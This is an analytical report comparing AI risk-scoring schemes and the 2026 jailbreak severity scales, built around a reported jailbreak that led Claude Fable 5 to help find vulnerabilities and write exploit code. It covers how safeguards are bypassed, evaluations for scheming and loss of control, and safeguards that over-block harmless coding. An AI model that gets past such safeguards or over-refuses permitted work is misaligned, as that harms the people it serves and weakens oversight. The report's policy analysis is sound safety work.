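A month later, Aguirre (2025), one of the institute's founders, published a revised version of the tiers in *Keep the Future Human*. Under the revision, autonomy also counts as strong if a system "can easily be made to" act without much oversight. This matters for language models because a fairly simple program can feed a model's answers back to it, connect it to other software and let it work through a long task. Under the original wording, a developer could avoid a strong autonomy rating by selling the model without that program and leaving customers to add it.

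Aguirre also drops the requirement for formal proof in RT3. The developer would instead submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers could then meet the tier's requirements with today's technology, at least in principle, but the authority would have to judge an argument instead of checking a proof.

The training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is a hundred times the EU's threshold and ten times California's. A developer with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running at half their peak speed, would take nearly eight months to reach it. Aguirre wants to stop AI systems from operating too quickly as well as from becoming too powerful, so the proposal also limits running speed, which the EU and California laws do not. That limit, 10²⁰ operations per second, is roughly the combined peak speed of 100,000 H100s.

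What counts as one system is harder to define when it is running. Aguirre defines speed as the compute used to produce the next output in a series, divided by the time between outputs, and suggests the speed of the whole computing cluster as an approximation. The two figures may be close if a single AI system uses every chip to work on one problem, but they would be very different if a company used the same cluster to hold a million separate conversations.

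Aguirre also counts training compute more strictly than the European Commission does. Suppose a developer uses 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train a small model on the outputs of a parent model that took 3 × 10²⁵. The Commission lets the developer leave out the parent's training, so the small model stays below 10²⁵. Aguirre would add the two, for a total of 3.4 × 10²⁵.

In his example of how the limits might work, American developers would register every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. Large clusters of AI chips would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. An international agency, modelled on the one for nuclear energy, could later lower the limits as training methods improved, or raise them if developers could prove that their systems were safe. This would keep the limits up to date if the countries involved could agree on each change. Both versions of the tiers remain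 proposals.

### The ten-axis Autonomous AI Index

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, offers formulas for some of the properties that the institute only illustrates with examples. To measure autonomy, an evaluator counts the actions the system takes on each task without interruption, divides each count by a cap, limits each result to 1 and averages the results. With a cap of 50 actions, a system that takes 10, 40 and 80 actions on three tasks gets 0.2, 0.8 and 1, an average of 0.67. Generality is the share of task families in which the system's average quality reaches a set standard. The evaluator then rescales each property's score so that, for example, 0 represents a well-tuned language model and 1 a team of experts.

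A regulator could use such a scale to define "strong autonomy" as a score of at least 0.75, which is Chojecki's requirement for a level he calls "baby AGI". The threshold would still be a matter of judgement, but two evaluators using the same tasks should get similar results.

The other eight axes are planning, memory, use of tools, self-revision, coordination, physical action, accuracy of the system's probability estimates, and economic output. Chojecki combines all ten with a weighted geometric mean:

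C = (x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × x₁₀^w₁₀)^(1/W)

Each x is a score between 0 and 1, each w is its weight, and W is the sum of the weights. Most axes have a weight of 1, but self-revision has 1.5. For software, the index omits physical action and raises the weights of planning, memory and tool use to 1.25. A software agent that scores 0.1 on self-revision and 0.8 on everything else gets 0.59, compared with 0.70 under an ordinary weighted average. If its self-revision score is 0, its index is 0.

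This has odd results at the bottom of the scale. Chojecki's two lowest levels cover fixed scripts and simple AI agents, and both have a self-revision score of 0 by definition. An agent that could hack into banks but never modified itself would therefore have the same index as a payroll script.

A system's level depends on its index, but the system must also pass a gate on each required axis, show that it improves itself, and keep working when its software environment changes. A system that scored 0.4 on coordination and 0.95 on every other axis would miss the "baby AGI" level, which requires 0.5 on coordination. This is reasonable for a measure of progress towards general intelligence, which Chojecki set out to build, but it would be badly misleading as a measure of risk, because a system that coordinates poorly may still be very good at hacking.

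For robots, the index can fall as danger rises. Chojecki treats safety as part of the ability to act in the physical world, and a single critical incident, such as a severe injury, sets the safety component to 0. Because the formulas multiply their components, the physical-action axis and then the whole index also fall to 0. The paper illustrates the scale with synthetic experiments and attaches no safeguards to its levels.

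### Canada's questionnaire

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires Canadian federal departments to complete the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* for each automated decision system. The directive covers any software or statistical model that makes an administrative decision about a client, such as whether to grant a benefit, or helps an official make one. The department answers the tool's questions itself at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, then publishes the final results.

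The 65 risk questions fall into six areas, and the answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169.

| Area | Example of what it covers | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project | Whether the clients include disadvantaged groups | 22 |
| System | What the system can do and who built it | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether anyone can explain its outputs | 15 |
| Decision | What kind of decision it makes or supports | 8 |
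| Impact | Effects on rights, health and income, and how long they last | 52 |
| Data | Whether it uses personal information | 55 |

Another 41 questions ask about mitigation, meaning the department's consultations and its safeguards for data quality, fair procedure and privacy. These are worth up to 77 points. If the department gets at least 80 percent of them, it may deduct 15 percent from the raw score:

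current score = raw score, if mitigation is below 61.6 points

current score = 0.85 × raw score, if mitigation is 61.6 points or more

The current score as a percentage of 169 determines the impact level, and the level determines many of the department's duties. The government amended the directive in June 2025. The 2023 version set these requirements, among others:

| Level | Score | Expert review | Final decision | Staff training | Approval |
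|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | System may decide alone | None | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | System may decide alone | Documentation | None |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human must decide | Documentation and courses | Deputy head of the department |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human must decide | Documentation and recurring courses, with checks that staff completed them | Treasury Board |

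From Level II upwards, a department could publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. For a Level I system, the department only had to publish a general explanation of common results, but at higher levels it had to explain the particular decision to any client who was refused a benefit.

Suppose a department wants to automate decisions on a housing benefit, and its raw score is 95. That is 56 percent of the maximum, which puts the system in Level III. With 61 mitigation points the system stays there, but with 62 the deduction applies and the score falls to 80.75, or 48 percent. That puts the system in Level II, where the 2023 requirements don't require a human to make the final decision.

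The deduction can lower a system by only one level, and only if its raw score is no more than about 18 percent above a threshold. A department needs at least 62 mitigation points to get any deduction. It can reach 62 without earning any points for consultation, because the other safeguards are worth up to 67.

Because the areas are added together, low scores in some can hide a severe impact on people. A system with the maximum score for both impact and decision but 0 in the other four areas would total 60, or 36 percent, which puts it in Level II, for moderate impact. No real project is likely to score this way, but the example shows how much the level depends on matters other than harm to clients. The data questions alone are worth slightly more than the impact questions.

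Missing information also lowers the score. Under the tool's instructions, departments choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so a department that has never investigated how its system affects people with disabilities may score lower than one that has investigated and found a problem. Anthropic and OpenAI did the reverse when they applied stronger safeguards to models whose abilities they couldn't rule out.

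The scheme has practical advantages over the other proposals because departments all use the same form and the public can read the results. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, which a department filed before the 2025 update, gives a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29 for a system that sorts and triages content. The mitigation score was too low for a deduction, so the current score was also 30, which put the system in Level I. The form then lists the requirements for that level, under which the system may make decisions without direct human involvement.

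The government has also changed the questionnaire as it learned from using it. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the 2025 update added more detailed questions about systems, algorithms and impacts. Departments must update their assessments when a system's functions or uses change. But the tool applies to individual administrative systems and was never meant for deciding whether a company may release a general-purpose model.

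### Capability set against safety

Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, has built a risk index for general-purpose models that takes safeguards into account from the start. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covers models from 15 developers and four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. Concordia tests the models itself and gives each one a capability score and a safety score, which are combined in the Risk Index. The capability tests include exploiting software flaws and correcting laboratory protocols. The safety tests measure whether models refuse harmful requests, resist jailbreaks and answer honestly.

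The simplest rule of this kind would multiply a model's capability score by its shortfall in safety. A model with 80 for capability and 90 for safety would have an index of 80 × 0.10, or 8. A model with 50 for capability and 40 for safety would have an index of 50 × 0.60, or 30, so the less capable model would count as nearly four times as risky. Similarly, in Concordia's results, the GPT and Claude families had consistently low Risk Indices for all four dangers, even though they include some of the most capable models.

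Concordia's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found that the highest index any model had reached rose over the previous year by 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biological weapons, 17 percent for chemical weapons and 50 percent for loss of control. Reasoning models were much more capable than others but no safer. In one test, only 40 percent of models refused more than four fifths of harmful biology requests, and 35 percent refused fewer than half.

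These percentages describe changes in the index, so a 50 percent rise doesn't mean a disaster has become 50 percent more likely. The index also has no threshold at which a developer must act. It is most useful for comparing developers and for spotting a new model that is more capable than its predecessor but refuses harmful requests no more often.

The safety score is less informative for models that anyone can download. Concordia found that these "open-weight" models had roughly the same safety scores as models available only through their developers, but Aguirre notes that users generally remove most safeguards from open models.

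### Zones instead of an overall score

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sorts models into three zones. A model in the green zone is suitable for routine deployment with continuous monitoring. If a model is in the yellow zone, its developer should strengthen the safeguards and control its deployment. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until the developer has adequately reduced the risk.

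The laboratory sets the boundaries by first identifying outcomes it considers unacceptable, marked by "red lines", and then concrete scenarios that could lead to them, marked by "yellow lines". Evaluators describe each scenario by where the model will run, who or what poses the threat, and which abilities the threat depends on. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 also considers both use and ability, grading risk by application scenario, level of intelligence and scale.

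The evaluators tested 18 models and rated each model separately for each danger, so a model could be in the green zone for cyberattacks and the yellow zone for persuasion. No model reached the red zone for any danger.

| Danger | Result, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All green |
| Uncontrolled AI research | All green |
| Self-replication | Mostly green, with some reasoning models yellow |
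| Deception and scheming | Mostly green, with some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Mostly yellow |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Fraud by groups of AI agents | No zone assigned |

Assessing each danger separately lets the laboratory say when it knows little about one of them. For biological and chemical weapons, the evaluators wanted more detailed threat models before making a stronger claim.

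But zones don't show changes that stay within a zone. The laboratory found that safety scores for cyberattacks were gradually declining among newer models, though every model was still in the green zone. Concordia's index for the same danger rose 31 percent over a similar period. The two results are compatible because a model can become considerably more dangerous and still be below the yellow line. The zone is what a reader needs to decide whether to act today, but the trend is more useful for planning next year's safeguards.

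These results are now old, and AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* lists a newer version, F1.5, with tests of more recent models. The zones have no legal force, so a red result from a research laboratory in Shanghai wouldn't require an American developer to suspend anything.

### Whether safeguards may lower the score

These schemes all rate a system from its properties or from answers to questions about it, and none estimates how likely a given harm is. They differ in who does the rating and in what the developer can do to improve the rating.

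| Scheme | Who rates the system | How the inputs combine | Mandatory? | Can safeguards lower the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute tiers | Not specified | Count of strong properties, with a gate on compute | No | No |
| Autonomous AI Index | Whoever runs the tests | Weighted geometric mean, with gates for each level | No | Not designed to measure risk |
| Canada's assessment | The department that uses the system | Sum, with a fixed deduction | Yes | Yes, by 15 percent |
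| Concordia's Risk Index | Concordia | Capability set against safety | No | Yes, by varying amounts |
| Shanghai zones | The laboratory | Separate zone for each danger | No | In part, since some tests count refusals |

There is a good argument for letting safeguards lower a risk score. If hiring safety drivers doesn't lower a taxi company's score, the company has less reason to hire them.

A lower score usually brings weaker requirements. In the Canadian housing example, good records and privacy protection helped remove the requirement for a human to make the final decision, but those safeguards serve a different purpose. An audit trail may help explain a wrongful refusal months later, but an official could have stopped it before the family lost its home.

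A score can also count a safeguard that later disappears. Users may remove a model's refusals, or a department may cut the staff who handle appeals. Canada deals with this by requiring regular updates, which work only if the department reports the change. A revised score would come too late for a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

The Future of Life Institute avoids both problems by leaving safeguards out of the tier and considering them when the developer seeks approval. An RT2 system stays in RT2 however well its developer protects it, but good safeguards can help the developer show that the risk of major harm is low enough for release. Aguirre's proposal for legal liability follows the same principle. Developers of highly autonomous, general and capable systems would have to pay for any harm the systems caused, even if the developers had been careful. A developer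 that could show the expected harm was negligible would return to the ordinary rules and generally pay only if it was at fault.

This approach rewards safeguards without making the system look less hazardous than it is. It also takes more work, because somebody has to assess the safeguards in detail for every system above the lowest tiers, while Canada's fixed deduction requires only a simple calculation. Publishing the figures separately is a compromise that takes less work. Canada's results form already lists the raw, mitigation and current scores side by side, so a reader can distinguish a fairly harmless system from a more hazardous one with good safeguards, even when both are in Level II.

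## Scores that rate jailbreaks: the severity scales of 2026

Concordia's index gives a model credit for its safeguards. Any scheme that does this depends on the safeguards holding against jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to do what it should refuse. In 2026 Anthropic and then an industry body published scales for rating the severity of individual jailbreaks. Both are modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates flaws in ordinary software.

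These scales rate failures of safeguards, not whole systems. A dangerous model released without safeguards would have no jailbreaks to score, although it would be riskier than a well-guarded one.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

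On 12 June the US Commerce Department placed both models under export controls, effective immediately. Anthropic had to cut off all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own non-citizen staff, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

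The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, officials had heard similar reports about several other companies, and the department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. No government had used such powers to restrict an AI model before.

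The administration described the problem as a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", meaning one that works for only a few requests, and said it had received only "verbal evidence". On 26 June, CNAS still considered the severity unresolved.

I think both positions were reasonable on 12 June. The government had a warning from a company it trusted about a model that had exceptional hacking abilities and had been in public use for three days. It had little reason to assume that the reported behaviour was the worst the technique could produce. Anthropic was losing its newest products over a finding it had not seen in writing and that seemed to involve ordinary security work.

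Anthropic then compared Fable 5 with other models and published its conclusions in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed only routine defensive work, which Fable 5's classifiers block as a safety margin.

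Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the same Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That assessment covers the safeguards as a whole and doesn't settle how serious this one failure was.

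The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, while Anthropic was still discussing wider access to Mythos 5 with the government.

### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

At the start of July, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale covers only cyberattacks. An assessor rates each jailbreak on four axes:

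- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other AI models. The rating runs from 0 to 4. A 4 means that the output is at an expert's level or makes experts significantly faster, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack that the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability gets 0.
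- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

Capability gain, the first axis, concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponisation, the third, concerns expertise in handling language models. A jailbreak might give expert attackers a lot of help but work only for someone who has spent months learning how to prompt the model. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because an attacker who has to sort good results from bad ones still supplies much of the expertise.

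The assessor adds the four ratings, and a table converts the sum into a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, so it would be a mistake to average the levels or treat two mediums as a critical. If each level were four times as serious as the one below, for example, a critical jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a low one.

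Capability gain is also a gate, a condition on one input that decides the band regardless of the others. If it is rated 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, even if the technique is public, easy to use and effective on every kind of task.

Above the gate, a high rating on one axis can make up for a low one on another. A jailbreak rated 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other three axes has a sum of 4, while one rated 2 for capability gain and 1 on each of the others has a sum of 5. Yet the first could easily be more dangerous, for instance if it exposed an unknown flaw in software that most banks use.

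Anthropic handles such cases by letting an assessor raise the calculated level but never lower it. One reason to raise it is an output so severe that it needs a response even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. Others are that the developer has no fix in sight, or that the jailbreak becomes materially worse when combined with other unresolved findings. The draft is somewhat unclear about whether an assessor may also raise a jailbreak that stopped at the gate.

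The levels are supposed to guide how quickly Anthropic responds. For jailbreaks at the most severe level, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, the company promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity.

### The moving baseline

The baseline is the set of tools that an assessor compares the jailbroken model with. Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component that many Java programs use, to show how the baseline changes. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

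If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and used it to find Log4Shell, the capability gain would have been above zero and the other three axes would have counted, because Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found the flaw at that time. Today every scanner detects it, so a jailbreak with the same result has a capability gain of 0. Scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 even though the model behaves the same way in both cases.

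Because of this, the scale doesn't go out of date the way a fixed compute threshold does. But a jailbreak can fall to CJS-0 just because other developers' models have caught up, much as a model could drop out of scope under Kumar and Manning's moving compute threshold.

Log4Shell is a favourable example because defenders have had years to patch it. If five widely available models could find a flaw that nobody had patched, the capability gain from jailbreaking a sixth would again be 0, but the servers would still be exposed and more people could attack them. A low level therefore means that the jailbreak adds little to the danger, but the danger itself may be growing.

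Anthropic answers that defenders should be able to use Fable 5 to find and fix whatever other models can already find. Security researchers have long held that finding vulnerabilities and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers. This is a good argument for letting the model find flaws, but a weaker one for letting it write code that exploits them. Anthropic itself tries to stop Fable 5 from generating such code, and the Amazon report included one case of it.

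A jailbreak's discoverability score usually rises over time, since a technique that only one laboratory knows may be on social media a month later. Meanwhile, new tools lower its capability gain. A CJS level is thus hard to interpret without the date of the assessment and a list of the tools the assessor used for comparison.

### The Frontier Model Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. It too covers cyberattacks and has four ratings, each from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the ends of each range:

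| Rating | Group | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Severity | No improvement on existing models and tools | Abilities similar to those of a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Severity | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without a redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Likelihood | Highly knowledgeable people must steer it | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
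| Ease of discovery | Likelihood | Requires heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The framework adds the scores for severity and likelihood to get a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain sets both a ceiling and a floor on that rating. The ceiling works much like Anthropic's gate, since a jailbreak that offers nothing new can't get a high rating just because it is easy to find. The floor should help with the bank example, because low scores on other factors could not completely offset a large capability gain.

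Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbroken model that helps someone knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. Criminals already sell that service, so the capability gain is 0 unless the model makes the attack better than one the attacker could buy. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak with a 0 can still be harmful. The score means the developer should deal with it through its usage policies and the usual ratings for software flaws.

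The lowest capability gain rating, 0, is based on comparing the jailbroken model with other tools, while the highest, 3, is based on comparing it with a model that has no safeguards. For a model like Fable 5, whose less restricted twin is far ahead of most tools, the two comparisons support the same rating. But a complete jailbreak of a weak model would fit both ratings, because the model would behave as if it had no safeguards and still offer an attacker nothing new. The ceiling suggests that the correct rating is 0, so a jailbreak can get a low rating even when the safeguards have failed completely.

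The Forum invited comments on version 1.0 until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime. Tom's Hardware found the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write it.

A score without a baseline can rank the same jailbreaks quite differently. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* uses this formula:

score = 10 × (0.25 × V + 0.15 × M + 0.3 × R + 0.3 × F)

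V is the share of vendors whose models the jailbreak affects, M is the share of models it affects, R is the share of subjects an attacker can adapt it to, and F is the average fidelity of the output. A jailbreak that affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, adapts to 2 of 3 subjects and has 80 percent fidelity scores 6.95 out of 10. Success against more vendors raises this score, but on the two newer scales the capability gain falls if many vendors' models can already give an attacker the same help.

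### Who chooses the comparison tools

A capability gain of 0 overrides everything else on Anthropic's scale, so the choice of comparison tools may decide the result. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question that might benefit from common industry practices.

It can be difficult to decide what counts as available. GPT-5.5 was among Anthropic's comparison models, but it has safeguards of its own. It clearly belongs in the baseline if it helps anyone who asks, but less clearly if an attacker has to jailbreak it first. According to CNAS, the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. One assessor could therefore count the model's blocked abilities as practically available, while another could object that most criminals lack the institute's skills.

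Reliability matters as well. Suppose a jailbroken model finds a certain kind of flaw in 9 out of 10 attempts, and an older model finds it in 1 out of 20. An attacker who tries each model once on 1,000 programs with such a flaw would expect 900 successes with the first and only 50 with the second. Anthropic's account of the June tests omits the success rates and how much help the other models had in knowing where to look. A jailbreak scores lower on the draft scale if its output is unreliable, so in fairness an assessor should hold the comparison tools to the same standard.

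CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency run the assessment. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry, and judge it on four axes of their own:

- universality, or how many requests and subjects it works for
- depth, which distinguishes a single exchange from a long conversation or extended autonomous work
- unlocks, or how dangerous the resulting content is, with abilities that are already available counting as low
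- diffusion, or how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique

Neither of the other scales has a separate axis for depth. Depth could matter a great deal, because a model that will carry out a whole operation is more useful to an attacker than one that answers a single forbidden question. Government assessors would also have less commercial reason than a developer to pick a flattering baseline, but they might have political reasons, especially if their own department had already ordered a model offline.

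### The June jailbreak under the zero gate

On Anthropic's evidence, the jailbreak in the Amazon report had a capability gain of 0, because weaker models could do everything Fable 5 did in it. The scoring would have stopped there, at CJS-0, the same level as finding Log4Shell today, even though the discovery took two models offline worldwide. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also judged the jailbreak "minor" at most, but admitted knowing very little about the specifics.

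But the June case is a poor test of the scale. Anthropic first outlined the four axes in the same post in which it argued that the jailbreak was minor, and the rule that decides the case in its favour came out a few days later. The rule may still be a good one, since Anterola and colleagues also count only the harm that an AI system adds, for sound reasons. The rule would be more convincing if assessors outside the dispute applied it to several jailbreaks and reached similar levels.

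Timing would have been a problem even with a perfect scale. Officials had to decide on 12 June whether to leave the model online, but Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon over about two weeks. A jailbreak report, like a capability test, gives only a lower bound, since others may get more from the same technique.

Anthropic's precaution with Claude Opus 4 suggests an alternative. Raters could presume some capability gain until the comparison is complete, then lower the rating if other tools match the result. The CJS draft has no such provisional rating, and the raise-only rule could make one awkward to add because a cautious first level could never be lowered.

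### Developers scoring their own failures

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that developers have a reason to understate the severity of jailbreaks, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. In FAR.AI's experience, companies listen to reports but dispute their severity and decide alone when to update safeguards.

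The raise-only rule gives limited protection against this. It stops a manager from lowering a finished score just before a launch, but most of the judgement goes into the four ratings. A developer that wants a low level can avoid the rule by rating the capability gain as 0.

Secrecy can also lower the score, because under the CJS draft a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get 0 for discoverability. Anthropic's reporting programme for Fable 5's cyber safeguards requires no confidentiality agreement, but Anthropic and OpenAI both require one in their programmes for biological and chemical weapons. If the companies extended the scale to those dangers, the agreements would help to keep ratings low, even though someone else could find the same jailbreak independently. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research in which simple public methods produced tens to hundreds of universal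 jailbreaks in two of the four leading models tested.

They support Anthropic's draft as the start of a common standard but want outsiders to be able to challenge the result. Developers would publish their scoring rules, and an independent expert would hear appeals. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and the decision would appear in published statistics. Later, an independent clearinghouse would score all reports, much as the CERT Coordination Center has received reports of software flaws and coordinated fixes since 1988.

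The Fable 5 programme already allows part of this. Anyone can submit a jailbreak, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. A researcher can therefore dispute a CJS-0 in public, although Anthropic pays nothing for the work.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* raises a similar objection to a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates. The author would prefer a standards group such as OWASP to maintain it, though he has a stake in the answer as a founding member of OWASP's project for scoring AI vulnerabilities. He also points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. A developer can test what a jailbreak unlocks, but often only the customer knows which systems the model can reach.

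## Whether the scores measure risk

A developer and an outside expert could give a jailbreak the same score and both be wrong about the danger. A score therefore needs validity as well as agreement between scorers. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of risk.

A score's validity depends on how people use it. A count of how often safety drivers grab the wheel may be good evidence about a self-driving taxi in dry weather but poor evidence about the same taxi in snow. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI. A model's result on a mathematics exam supports a claim about similar exams, but a claim about reasoning in general needs more evidence. A risk score needs even more, because it has to connect current test results to future harm.

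Anyone checking a score can ask whether its inputs cover the hazard, whether the designers had a good reason for combining them that way, whether different scorers get the same result, and whether higher-scoring systems go on to cause more harm. Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022), in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, add that a good metric should be monotonic, meaning that a safer system always gets a better score.

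### Whether the inputs cover the hazard

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) recommends defining a concept precisely before designing a test for it. Test designers often skip this step. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. The designers of about half the benchmarks set out to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without clearly defining it. Only 16 percent of the studies used statistical tests to compare models.

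Without a definition, it is hard to notice what a test leaves out. For instance, a harmlessness benchmark of questions about drugs and bombs provides little evidence about whether an AI agent will delete a customer's files.

A test can also measure something other than what its name suggests. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared models' safety benchmark scores with their general ability and found that the two rose together on many benchmarks. A better safety score may therefore just mean that a model is more capable. This is a problem for schemes like Concordia's that weigh capability against safety, because the two inputs may partly measure the same thing.

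RiskRubric has a similar problem. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a computer security non-profit, launched it in September 2025 to grade AI models from A to F. Its first version had six inputs, or "pillars": transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation. According to the launch post, *Democratizing AI Safety with RiskRubric.ai* (2025), models with good security almost always had better safety scores too. The post presents this as a sign that security work prevents harm. But the security tests include jailbreaks and the safety tests look for harmful content, so the two pillars may be counting some of the same failures twice.

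The post also found that stricter protections often make a model less transparent to its users, for example when it refuses a request without explaining why. A developer that adds such a protection may gain points for security but lose more for transparency, giving the safer model a worse score. This would violate Piorkowski and colleagues' monotonic property.

### Adding and multiplying ratings

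Suppose an assessor rates two systems from 0 to 4 on capability, autonomy and access, meaning how many people can use them.

| System | Capability | Autonomy | Access | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 12 |

The sum ranks A as more dangerous than B, while the product ranks B higher. The sum is compensatory, so A's high capability and autonomy make up for its lack of access. In the product, a single 0 makes the whole score 0. That might make sense if nobody could ever use A, but its developer's staff probably can, and so could anyone who stole it.

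The ratings can't be used to decide which rule is right because they are ordinal, meaning they show only the order of the levels. A 4 is higher than a 3, but nothing establishes that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 0 to 1. The assessor could replace 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 with 0, 2, 4, 5 and 6 without changing the order. System A's sum would then be 6 + 6 + 0 = 12 and system B's 5 + 4 + 4 = 13, so B would rank higher.

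The product has the same weakness unless 0 really means "none". If the assessor labels the five levels 1 to 5, the products are 25 for A and 36 for B. If the top level is labelled 10 instead of 5, they become 100 and 36, and the ranking reverses. The only rankings that stay the same under any relabelling are those where one system is at least as high as the other on every input.

Adding a likelihood rating to a severity rating has a clear meaning if each step on both scales represents the same multiple. If each step is a factor of ten, for example, adding the ratings is like adding exponents, and is equivalent to multiplying likelihood by severity. The bands in Wisakanto and colleagues' adaptation of nuclear risk assessment can work this way because they can be orders of magnitude. Most rating scales for AI have no such fixed steps.

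Older versions of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the model for the 2026 jailbreak scales, had this problem too. They assigned a number to each rating and combined the numbers with a formula. *Towards Improving CVSS* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2018) criticised the system's designers for doing arithmetic on ordinal ratings without justifying the formula. For version 4.0, released in 2023, the designers grouped the possible combinations of ratings into 270 sets, had experts compare them, and used the comparisons to rank the sets.

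The same approach could work for jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum's four ratings, each from 0 to 3, allow only 256 combinations, so a panel of experts could compare representative cases directly. The result would still depend on the experts' judgement, but they would be judging whole jailbreaks instead of assigning numbers whose sum has no fixed meaning.

### Cox's results on risk matrices

Many organisations combine just two ratings, likelihood and severity, in a coloured grid called a risk matrix. Green cells are low risks and red cells are high ones. Cox (2008) worked out the mathematical limits of these grids in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*

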